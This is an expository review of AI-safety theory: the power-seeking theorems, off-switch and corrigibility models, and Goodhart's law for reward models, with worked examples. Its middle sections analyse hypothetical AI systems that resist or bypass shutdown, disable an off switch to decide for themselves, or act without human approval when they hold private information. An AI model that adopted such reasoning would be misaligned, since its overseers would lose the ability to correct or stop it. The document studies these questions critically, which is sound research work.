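Several results now support the rule that model size and text should grow at about the same rate. All three of Hoffmann's methods agree on it after the refit. Porian and colleagues found exponents of 0.50 and 0.52 using different code and data, so their result is less likely to share a fault with Hoffmann's than another analysis of the same runs would be. Some estimates are higher. Porian and colleagues mention that DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2, possibly because it reused some of the text. Czech and colleagues got 0.56 to 0.57 when they fitted the formula only to the smaller reconstructed Chinchilla runs.

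These differences are small compared with the disagreement the rule was meant to settle. If a developer's compute budget grows by a factor of 10,000, the best number of tokens per parameter stays the same when a is 0.5, falls to a bit more than a quarter of its old value when a is 0.57, and falls to about 1/70 of it when a is 0.73, Kaplan's value.

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is much less certain. It depends on what counts as a parameter, and the full error from an off-centre parabola carries over into it. Small uncertainties in the exponents also grow over a long extrapolation. Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for compute budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more.

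Kaplan's recommendation to spend most of a growing budget on larger models is wrong, because correcting the count, the warmup and the tuning removes the evidence for it and gives a different exponent. Chinchilla's rule of scaling model size and training data roughly equally holds as stated. Its figure of 20 tokens per parameter is still a reasonable estimate, but with a much wider margin of error than the original paper reported.

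## Power-seeking theorems: a result generalized while its interpretation was narrowed

AI researchers have long worried that a capable AI system would seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Steve Omohundro conjectured this in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later called the idea instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) turned part of it into theorems about which choices are best for most goals.

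The proofs have no known serious error, unlike those for Adam and for Feldman's bound, but it has been hard to work out what they imply. Between 2019 and 2022, Alex Turner and several coauthors proved their results under weaker and weaker assumptions. Meanwhile, Turner withdrew one claim after another about what the results meant, and by 2023 he thought the original work had almost no practical bearing on alignment.

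### Optimal policies and POWER

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, a standard model of decisions made one step at a time. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state based on the current state and action alone. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. An agent with γ close to 1 is called farsighted. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible expected total of these discounted rewards.

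In a small example from Turner's explainer, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an agent can either take some candy or wait and then choose between a chocolate bar and a hug. Once it has one of the three, it stays in that state forever. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random draw, uniform between 0 and 1.

A farsighted agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up. Each of the three final states is equally likely to be the best, and the agent can reach two of them only by waiting, so waiting is optimal for 2/3 of reward functions. A very shortsighted agent compares only the rewards for candy and for waiting, so waiting is optimal for half of them. In general, the share of reward functions that make waiting optimal is 1/2 + γ/6.

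Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve goals in general. They define the POWER of a state (in capitals, to distinguish it from the everyday word) as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

V\*(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the factor in front converts the total into an average reward per step. In the example, the candy state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random draw, while the waiting state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Waiting therefore gives the agent more POWER, and it is also the better choice for most reward functions.

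### Corrections to the early versions

A post accompanying the first version of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power. Two other researchers, Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, soon pointed out that the paper's results did not show this.

Turner's correction, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, followed in December 2019. In its example, a student can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to a trade school, which leads to a third. A trade school graduate can still go on to college, so trade school keeps all three careers open. If only the careers carry rewards and the student is farsighted, trade school has a POWER of 3/4 and college has 2/3. But for 2/3 of reward functions, the best career is one of the two that college leads to, so the student should go straight to college even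 though it has less POWER.

Turner knew of no mistake in the proofs but softened the post in December 2020, rewriting it to give conditions under which seeking power is more likely to be optimal.

The theorems still assumed that every state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution. Otherwise, according to the explainer, there could be silly cases in which only candy ever has a reward. In the candy game, any continuous shared distribution gives 2/3 for a farsighted agent, because each final state is still equally likely to have the highest reward.

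The shape of the reward distribution can matter for shortsighted agents in longer games. The explainer describes a game in which one path leads straight to a dead end, while the other passes through two more states and then offers a choice of two final ones. Each reward is distributed like the larger of two uniform draws, so high rewards are common and low ones are rare. The value of the longer path is a weighted average of several rewards, so it is less likely than a single reward to be very high. With a discount factor γ of 0.12, most reward functions therefore favour the dead end over the path that offers a choice.

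The explainer gives this majority as about 91%, which can't be right. If y is the value of the longer path, the dead end beats it with probability 1 − E[y²]. The average reward is 2/3, so y averages at least 2/3, and the probability is at most 1 − 4/9, or about 56%. The actual figure is about 51%. The qualitative conclusion still holds, but only narrowly, and the majority switches back to the longer path once γ exceeds about 0.43. If the rewards are uniform, the dead end never wins a majority.

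### Counting permutations

According to an author's note of 21 July 2021 in the explainer, the theorems no longer required rewards to be independent and identically distributed. The new argument instead relies on counting rearrangements of a reward function.

Take any reward function that gives the three final states different rewards, such as 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign these numbers to candy, chocolate and a hug. Candy gets the 10 in two of them, and chocolate or the hug gets it in the other four. So for a farsighted agent, 2/3 of the rearrangements favour waiting, whatever the three numbers are and however they were chosen.

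Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements an orbit. They say that waiting *tends to be optimal* over taking the candy if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favour waiting as favour candy. They prove that this holds if the options after waiting contain a copy of the options after taking the candy and the agent can't reach those options by another route. "Contain a copy" means that the states can be relabelled so that the agent could do everything after waiting that it could do after taking the candy.

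A looser condition is enough for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, because that average depends only on where the agent ends up. If shutdown is a single state with no exit, and the agent could instead settle permanently in several other states, most rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown. The same result covers any single state, however harmless, so most rearrangements also favour not staying forever at the exact centre of a room.

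The theorem requires an exact copy, and a little irregular randomness in the environment can rule one out. Turner and colleagues left approximate copies to future work. In this respect the theorem is as fragile as the exact version of natural latents, although a small irregularity presumably doesn't eliminate the tendency to seek power.

### Where the majority flips

The permutation theorem holds without any assumption about which goals are likely, but predicting what an agent will do still requires knowing how likely each rearrangement is. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* notes that counting weights every rearrangement equally, though in practice some are more likely than others because developers try to specify good reward functions.

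To see how much this matters, go back to the candy game with a farsighted agent and uniform rewards, and add a bonus b to the reward for candy. Candy is now the best final state with probability

b + (1 − b³)/3.

This is 1/3 without a bonus and reaches 1/2 when b is about 0.17, on a scale where the other rewards run from 0 to 1. With a bonus that large or larger, it is no longer true that most reward functions favour waiting.

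Alternatively, suppose developers deliberately make candy the best state in a share p of cases and leave the rewards to chance in the rest. Candy is then best with probability p + (1 − p)/3, which reaches 1/2 when p is 25%. The table shows how both breakdown points change when waiting leads to more final states.

| Final states available after waiting | Candy is best by chance | Bonus that flips the majority | Share of deliberate choices that flips it |
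|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 0.17 | 25% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.41 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 50% |

Extra options make the majority more robust, but if developers deliberately favour candy in more than half of cases, no number of alternatives will make waiting the usual choice. The theorem is still true because every reward function that favours candy has at least two rearrangements that favour something else, even though developers don't often choose them.

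The move to permutations therefore took the assumption about goals out of the theorem, but using the theorem to make a prediction still requires that assumption.

### Agents that are not optimal

Real systems seldom find the best policy, so a theorem about optimal policies might not apply to them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a property called retargetability. An agent's decisions are retargetable from candy to the other outcomes if, whenever its settings lead it to candy, swapping some of those settings leads it to one of the others. The settings can be rewards but don't have to be.

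If there are n separate ways to retarget the agent, and they all lead to different settings, then at least n times as many rearrangements favour the other outcomes as favour candy. The 2021 theorem guaranteed only that at least as many rearrangements favour waiting as favour candy. The new theorem also gives a minimum ratio, which is two to one in the candy game.

Any agent whose choices depend only on the expected utility of the outcomes is retargetable, whether it maximizes reward or always picks the worst outcome, but an agent that takes the candy regardless of its settings is not. What the agent is choosing between also matters. Someone who turns a steering wheel at random won't get far, but someone who drives to a randomly chosen destination will probably need fuel and a working car.

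Turner and Tadepalli applied this to *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room, however the rewards are changed. A better algorithm might learn to fetch either a key from the first room or a sword from another. If the key is worth more than the sword, the player can stay in the first room, but swapping their values sends the player out. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable, and they speculate that sufficiently advanced ones will produce agents that seek power in the real world. They also state that their results don't prove this, and are no cause for concern if the AI system shares human interests or isn't retargetable.

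### From a count to a prediction

Philosophers have mostly accepted the mathematics and questioned what follows from it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that rearrangements are "motivationally inert". An agent that values candy most will take the candy, whether or not it would have waited with different values.

The best reply is that the agent could easily have ended up with those other values. Developers cannot foresee everything a reward function favours when they choose it, and Turner and colleagues point out that it may be hard to specify one that does not favour seeking power. This is plausible, but it is a claim about developers and training, which counting rearrangements cannot establish.

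Thorstad's second objection is that the count depends on how one divides the world into states. Suppose the candy comes in ten wrappers of different colours, and the agent can choose which one to keep. If each colour is a separate final state, 10 of the 12 final states are now candy, and 5/6 of random reward functions favour taking the candy. Thorstad applies the same argument to shutdown by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements favour entering it.

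If this would work on a real agent, the danger is easy to fix. It might not work, because a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much the same, but then it is hard to see why we should infer anything about shutdown from the number of states either.

Defenders can answer that only differences relevant to plausible goals should count. An agent that wants to cure cancer or make money has no use for a thousand varieties of sheep-counting, but it can do many different things outside Dreamland. This seems right, but it replaces a theorem about every reward function with an argument about plausible ones, and someone has to specify which reward functions are plausible.

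The theorems also leave open how much power an agent would seek, and at whose expense. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of a person's goals, but most people wouldn't rob a bank, because they also care about other things. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without destroying all their competitors. POWER measures how well an agent can achieve its own goals, and an agent whose goal is to save the whales can seek it too.

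Turner and colleagues do not claim to have closed this gap. An early version of their paper stated that farsighted optimal agents would usually acquire resources. The published version offers only a conjecture that they tend to do so at the expense of other agents, and adds that there is no formal understanding yet of when seeking POWER disempowers others. One argument for the conjecture is that people control many of the resources an AI system might want and could interfere with its plans. That argument requires a model that includes people, but the basic theorems treat everyone else as part of the environment.

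Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental divergence*, tested instrumental convergence differently, using decision theory and agents with random desires. Gallow found that such agents, if rational, are still biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their own desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that they may favour keeping their options open, but argues that disempowering humanity might not do that, because it would leave fewer others to interact with. However, people are also the ones most likely to take away an AI system's options. Which effect is larger depends on what the system needs from people and the threat they pose to it, and a general bias towards keeping options open doesn't determine either.

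Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals but doubts that the claim predicts much. Without knowing an agent's final goals, one often can't say which option gives it more power. A fortune and a seat in government, for example, are useful for different things. POWER can rank any two states, but the ranking depends on the distribution of reward functions it averages over, so using it still requires an assumption about the agent's goals.

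The problem is smaller for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive for such an agent. Someone who controls nearly everything can get both the fortune and the seat in government, so we have less need to know which they would prefer. If Tarsney is right, the argument works best for systems much more powerful than any that exist.

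### What training does with rewards

Turner's own doubts are more fundamental because they concern the role of reward. The 2021 paper studies policies that are optimal for a reward function, which suggests that an agent trained with a reward will have that reward as its goal. But in most modern training, the reward only determines how the algorithm adjusts the network after each attempt. The network may come to pursue the reward, or it may pick up habits and goals that happened to earn reward during training. Turner and Tadepalli make this point in a footnote, where they acknowledge using the term "reward function" loosely.

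On 16 May 2023 Turner added a much stronger warning to the explainer, which he called "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He also wrote that the explainer gave a "cripplingly unrealistic" picture of reward and could harm readers' intuitions.

Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, then attacked a wider family of counting arguments, which infer that training will probably produce a dangerous system because there are more dangerous systems than safe ones. The essay reproduces an example in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are about 100 million possible sums, and nearly every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong. Someone counting functions would predict that the network had only memorized its examples, but it did well on new sums. Training doesn't pick at random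 from all the functions that fit, so the proportion of functions with some property is a poor guide to what training will produce. Turner listed the two power-seeking papers as examples of irrelevant counting arguments.

The addition example shows that counting can fail badly, but it doesn't show that training avoids power-seeking. The 2022 theorem also doesn't assume that training picks functions at random. It requires that changing the settings of the training process changes the trained agent's behavior accordingly, which one could in principle test by swapping rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would instil different internal goals. If so, the theorems might apply to those goals even if no system pursues reward for its own sake. Turner has since suggested something similar.

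The 2024 essay also excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act as agents, and Turner still lists AI systems told to carry out large-scale projects among the real dangers. This exception is now large, because leading developers train their models to work as agents. It makes the theorems somewhat more relevant than Turner's harshest remarks suggest, but those agents' goals still come from training and instructions rather than from a random rearrangement.

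The permutation theorems hold as stated. The original claim that optimal policies tend to seek power holds only if the environment has the right symmetries and "tend to" refers to a count that weights every rearrangement of a reward function equally. Whether trained AI systems will seek power over people is undecided. The theorems would support a prediction that they will only with further premises about which goals training produces and why those goals would lead a system to take power from people.

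## The off-switch game: how much human error the argument tolerates

An AI system can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist, as the power-seeking theorems suggest. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple situation in which a robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone because it is unsure what people want.

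The proof is short and correct, but it assumes that the human never makes mistakes and knows everything the robot knows. Later papers have dropped these and other assumptions one at a time.

### Why deferring never loses

The robot is considering one action and wants whatever is best for a human. It doesn't know U, the value of the action to that human. It has three options:

- act at once, which is worth U;
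- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it (worth U) or switch the robot off (worth 0).

A rational human who knows U allows the action only if U is at least 0. Waiting is therefore worth U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is never worse than either of the other options. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better on average.

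*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the original paper. A robot must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. It thinks the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, it has a 60% chance of approval, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking is better by only 0.5.

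The argument works because the human's decision depends on U. If lightning were as likely to disable the robot during a good action as during a bad one, the robot would gain nothing by exposing itself to lightning.

### The breakdown point

Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

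0.8 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × e = 0.8 − e.

This is more than 0.6 only if e is below 0.2, so the breakdown point is an error rate of 20%. The breakdown point falls as the robot becomes more confident.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 − e | 50% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.8 − e | 20% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.95 − e | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 0.999 − e | 0.1% |

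In each row, the robot should defer as long as the human makes mistakes less often than the robot would by acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example of when it sometimes shouldn't defer: a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

The stakes matter as well as the confidence. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derived a more general formula:

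value of deferring = p × (1 − e₁) × G − (1 − p) × e₂ × L.

Here p is the chance that the action is good, G is the average gain if it is, and L is the average loss if it isn't. The human blocks a good action with probability e₁ and allows a bad one with probability e₂. When p is 99% and the two error rates are equal, the breakdown point is 1% if L equals G, but about 34% if L is 50 times G. A confident robot can therefore still have a good reason to defer when a mistake would be very harmful.

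The formula assumes that the human is as likely to block an excellent action as a barely acceptable one, although Wängberg and colleagues present it as covering any pattern of human error. In the original paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. With that pattern of mistakes, the breakdown point in the second hotel example is about 8%, compared with about 1.2% if the owner is equally likely to err at every value of U.

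Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that doesn't know what anyone wants isn't much use. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding extra uncertainty to make it defer reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

### A robot with a faulty objective

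The theorem also assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are reasonable. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a single programming error violates this assumption. The robot can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot believe that the risky route is worth either 2 or 54.

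A robot with this error is still uncertain, but under every possibility it considers, the risky route is better than both the safe route and shutting down. Nothing the human says can change its decision, so the breakdown point is zero. In half of these cases, or 5% of the total, the human loses 50. These losses average 2.5 across all cases, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the human's expected payoff is negative.

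Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown orders helps because the human can order the safe route and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one, which is worth 0.9 on average. But the protection fails if the robot can bypass the point where the off switch works. A known remedy is to give the robot a reward for shutting down equal to the reward it would have expected from continuing. In Carey's simple version, the robot then accepts the switch if avoiding it would lower its expected reward even slightly, and avoids it if doing so would raise that reward even slightly.

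Carey argues that even a robot designed to allow for the possibility of a sign error could be faulty, because nobody can compute with every possible value function. Designers will therefore have to use approximations, which can contain errors too. Carey recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the system is faulty.

### Private information

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the human perfectly rational. In its main example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was made for. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows the payoff from running the code in each.

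| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can't tell which code it has. The human's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The assistant does better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The human's answers stay the same, but the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

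The human could remove the assistant's reason to act alone by checking the code. If the human manages to check it in a fraction r of cases, and the assistant doesn't know which ones, always asking is worth 1 + r and is the best policy once r reaches 75%.

Garber and colleagues proved that always deferring is optimal if the human knows everything the assistant knows, and that never deferring is optimal if the reverse is true. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In one example with three operating system versions, the assistant should always ask the human if the human knows only whether the version is 1.x or 2.0, but should run one type of code without asking if the human knows the exact version. Letting the assistant send messages to the human can also make it defer less, unless it can send enough to convey everything it has observed.

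This may not be a problem, since the human gets a higher payoff when the assistant acts alone. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, so an assistant that skips approval to increase the payoff could do harm. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

### Other decision rules

The case for deferring resembles the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes an agent foreseeably worse off. Neth points out that the theorem applies only to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, or works with ranges of probabilities, may prefer not to learn something. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so a real AI system would have to allow for its own mistakes. If there is any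 chance of a mistake, however small, there is some situation in which the system should refuse free information.

These points matter less in the basic game than in general. Waiting for a perfect human to decide is at least as good as the alternatives whatever U turns out to be, so a robot with any sensible attitude to risk should be willing to wait. The robot also doesn't have to update its beliefs, because the human's decision determines what happens.

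When the human can make mistakes, the robot's attitude to risk matters, but caution can favour deferring. For the robot that is 80% sure its action is good, a simple way to model risk aversion is to square its probability of getting at least 0 and its probability of getting +1. This raises the error rate above which it would rather act alone from 20% to about 24%, because the human prevents most of the bad outcomes. A much more cautious robot might switch itself off instead of waiting, but that failure to defer is fairly harmless.

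Neth's other objection is that the robot may misunderstand the human. In the second hotel example, if the robot mishears "yes" as "no" or the reverse 2% of the time, asking is worth about 39.7. Booking the room without asking is worth 40, so the robot should do that instead. A misheard answer has the same effect as a mistaken one, so the breakdown point applies to both kinds of error combined.

Designers could avoid unusual decision rules, but Neth replies that many people are sensitive to risk and may want AI systems that share this attitude.

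### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted another limit. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. In the example with values of +1 and −1, a robot that can find out the answer alone with error rate f gets 0.8 − f, so it prefers to ask the human only if the human's error rate is below f, which falls as the robot learns more.

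Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, developed this into an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it and reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell. In the post's example, an AI system is certain that people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. It therefore has a reason to ask about the colour but no reason to let people stop it.

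Russell replied that this could happen only if the designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. A system that started with a wide range of possible goals would keep asking and act cautiously. It would also need permission to keep observing people unless observing them was certain to be harmless. If the system settled on a goal slightly different from the true one, people might still get 99.9% of the possible benefit, far more than they could achieve unaided.

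Yudkowsky answered that a system stops asking when more information isn't worth what it takes to get it, which can happen long before the system is certain. It can foresee this and protect itself in advance. He also expects every learning rule anyone can currently state to end up far from human values. If some rule did work, the system would be safe because its goals were right, but it still wouldn't let people change it.

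According to the post, the disagreement depends on whether a system could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence would correct. Carey's sign error is a small example, so this can happen, but neither side has shown how likely it is. Russell's figure of 99.9% also depends on the assumption that a powerful system pursuing a slightly wrong goal would do little harm.

### Rewarding deference directly

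Because the uncertainty argument has limits, some researchers have built deference into an AI system's goals. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that to defer to people, a system needs both uncertainty and lexicographic utilities, which put some goals strictly ahead of others.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses weights to get much the same effect. The system receives five scores, one each for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. It maximizes a weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a safety violation. In a single round, it always waits for approval, regardless of the human's error rate or who has private information.

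The human's mistakes still make waiting less valuable. If an action is 80% likely to be good and the human errs 30% of the time, waiting is worth 0.5 and acting is worth 0.6. This system would wait anyway, just as it would wait for a decision from the toddler in the car.

Nayebi's theorems include error bounds. A failure means that the system acts without approval, shuts itself off, lies or does something irreversible. In a single round,

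probability of failure ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × model error).

The planning error is how far the system's average total score falls short of the best possible. The model error is the largest gap between the learned score and the true one. C depends on the safety margins, which measure how far apart the weights are. For example, suppose the weights are 10, 6, 5, 4 and 1, the task is worth between −1 and 1, and any irreversible step gets the full penalty. Then C is 1, and if both errors are 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 5%.

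The theorem requires a limit on the error in every possible situation, which is more demanding than a limit on the mean-squared error mentioned in the abstract. A learned score can be accurate on average but badly wrong in a rare case. If training reversed the sign of the score for waiting, the model error in this example would be at least 20, and the bound would be useless. To guarantee that the human benefits on average, Nayebi also assumes that the human always shuts the system down when the available information favours doing so, and that shutting down at the start does no harm on average.

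Over many rounds, the bound becomes far weaker. With discount rate γ and T rounds, the theorem multiplies it by

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1).

It also requires every safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest possible score in one round. Otherwise the system might accept a penalty now to gain later rewards. But the rules for the weights make M more than five times the smallest margin, so the margins can meet this requirement only if γ is below 1/11. For ten rounds, the multiplier then exceeds 2.5 billion. The guarantee that the human benefits over many rounds is weaker still, because it requires every safe round to be worth the maximum and allows no error.

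A better proof might give better numbers, but the existing one establishes almost nothing about systems that plan ahead. Nayebi called the framework "implementable" in the first version, but dropped that description in the version published in February 2026 and added that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

### Harms's corrections

In 2024 Max Harms proposed building AI systems whose only goal is to be corrigible. Part of the case was that corrigibility might act as an attractor. A nearly corrigible system would help its developers find and fix its remaining flaws, so a near miss could be recoverable. In 2025 Harms published a list of three flaws in the proposal and added warnings to the original essays.

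One flaw was a mathematical error. Harms had suggested that the system maximize people's power. The proposal defined power as how good the outcome is, by some set of values, when a person's request expresses those values, minus how good it is, by the same values, when the request expresses what the person really wants.

Suppose people are equally likely to want a house painted red or blue. The right colour is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and a ruined house −10. A system that always does as asked gets a power score of 0.5. A system that obeys only when the request differs from what the person really wants, and otherwise ruins the house, gets 5.5. Since people usually ask for what they want, this second system would nearly always ruin the house. None of the researchers who had read the proposal seem to have noticed this, and Harms now recommends discarding the formula.

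The other two flaws concern the attractor argument. Jeremy Gillen, who helped find the false lemma about natural latents, convinced Harms that a system can be almost corrigible in its behavior even if full corrigibility would require a completely different design. In that case, small improvements wouldn't make the system fully corrigible, and large ones could make things worse. Harms also now expects visible problems to disappear well before the underlying flaws do, so developers without a much better theory wouldn't know what to test. Harms still considers corrigibility a more promising target than human values as a whole.

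The off-switch theorem holds as stated. The broader claim, that uncertainty about human preferences makes a robot defer to the human, holds only under added conditions. The main ones are that the human's mistakes do less harm than the robot's would, that the human has enough of the relevant information, and that the robot's model of human preferences can be corrected. Harms's formula fails as a definition of corrigible behavior, and we don't yet know whether corrigibility is an attractor.

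## Goodhart's law: a conclusion that reverses with the shape of the error

A system that maximized Harms's power formula would nearly always have ruined the house, even though the formula looked like a reasonable measure of corrigibility. The general problem is known as Goodhart's law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) traces it to Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

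In AI, the measure is often a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an output. Developers use its scores to choose between outputs or to train another model. Here, Goodhart's law is the claim that raising the score eventually stops improving the outputs, or makes them worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* found that this often happens across a wide range of simulated environments.

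In the simplest mathematical model, a higher score always means a better output on average. That conclusion reverses if very large errors are a little more common, or if the size of the errors depends on how good the output is.

### Value plus error

Suppose each output has a true value V, and the reward model gives it the score U = V + X, where X is an error. A developer generates many outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N.

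If V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the expected value of an output with score u is

u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)).

Suppose value has variance 1 and error has variance 4, which makes the score a rather poor measure of value. The slope is then 1/5, so an output that scores 10 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 20 is worth 4. The score overstates value by a factor of five, but expected value keeps rising with the score. The only obstacle is the amount of sampling needed, since only about one output in 260,000 scores 10 or more.

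### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The table compares three error distributions, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Laplace distribution, which is two exponential curves back to back, is a borderline case that counts as light-tailed. The heavy-tailed distribution is a rescaled Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

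| Chance that the error exceeds | Normal | Laplace | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 34 | 1 in 49 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 620 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 2.8 million | 1 in 4,800 |

To see how this affects selection, suppose half the outputs are good and worth 1, and half are bad and worth 0. The next table gives the chance that an output with a given score is good.

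| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 82% | 80% | 86% |
| 3 | 92% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 80% | 60% |
| 100 | 100% | 80% | 51% |

A good output needs an error of 9 to score 10, while a bad one needs an error of 10. With normal errors, 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as 10, so the output is almost certainly good. With heavy-tailed errors, 9 is only 1.5 times as likely as 10. A very high score is then evidence of an enormous error and almost no evidence about the output, so the output's expected value falls back to the average.

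Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that this pattern holds in general when the value is bounded and the error is independent of it. Expected value approaches the maximum with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors and returns to the average with heavy-tailed ones. If the value can also be extreme, the result depends on how heavy its tail is relative to the error's. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that when both value and error follow power laws and the value has the heavier tail, very high scores are an excellent guide to the value.

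For small power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that the decline can begin once a developer keeps less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the outputs, where ρ is the overall correlation between score and value. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the developer would have to keep at least the top 14% to avoid it. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

They also simulated log-normal errors, which are heavy-tailed too, and found that value rose, fell, and then rose again to a new high. They warned that the computation might be unreliable. Gui and colleagues' theorem implies that the second rise cannot last, because value must eventually return to the average.

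If the error is independent of the true value, the worst possible outcome is a return to the average. For any given error, a higher true value makes it easier to reach the threshold, so the outputs that pass can't be worse on average than outputs in general. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 post that grew into the main paper on the subject, nevertheless called a return to the average "catastrophic". A reader objected that ending up where you started isn't a catastrophe. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting" in machine learning, and that a random action by a very capable system could be disastrous.

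### What ordinary data cannot show

In the second table, the heavy-tailed measure is better than the normal one at scores of 1 and 2. A developer who compared the two on ordinary outputs would therefore probably choose the heavy-tailed measure, which fails at higher scores.

The problem can be even harder to detect in advance. Suppose the errors are normally distributed except for one output in a million, whose error comes from the heavy-tailed distribution. A test on 10,000 outputs has a 99% chance of including none of these. The chance that an output is good rises to 99.6% at a score of 6, as it would if all the errors were normal, then falls to 64% at a score of 8.

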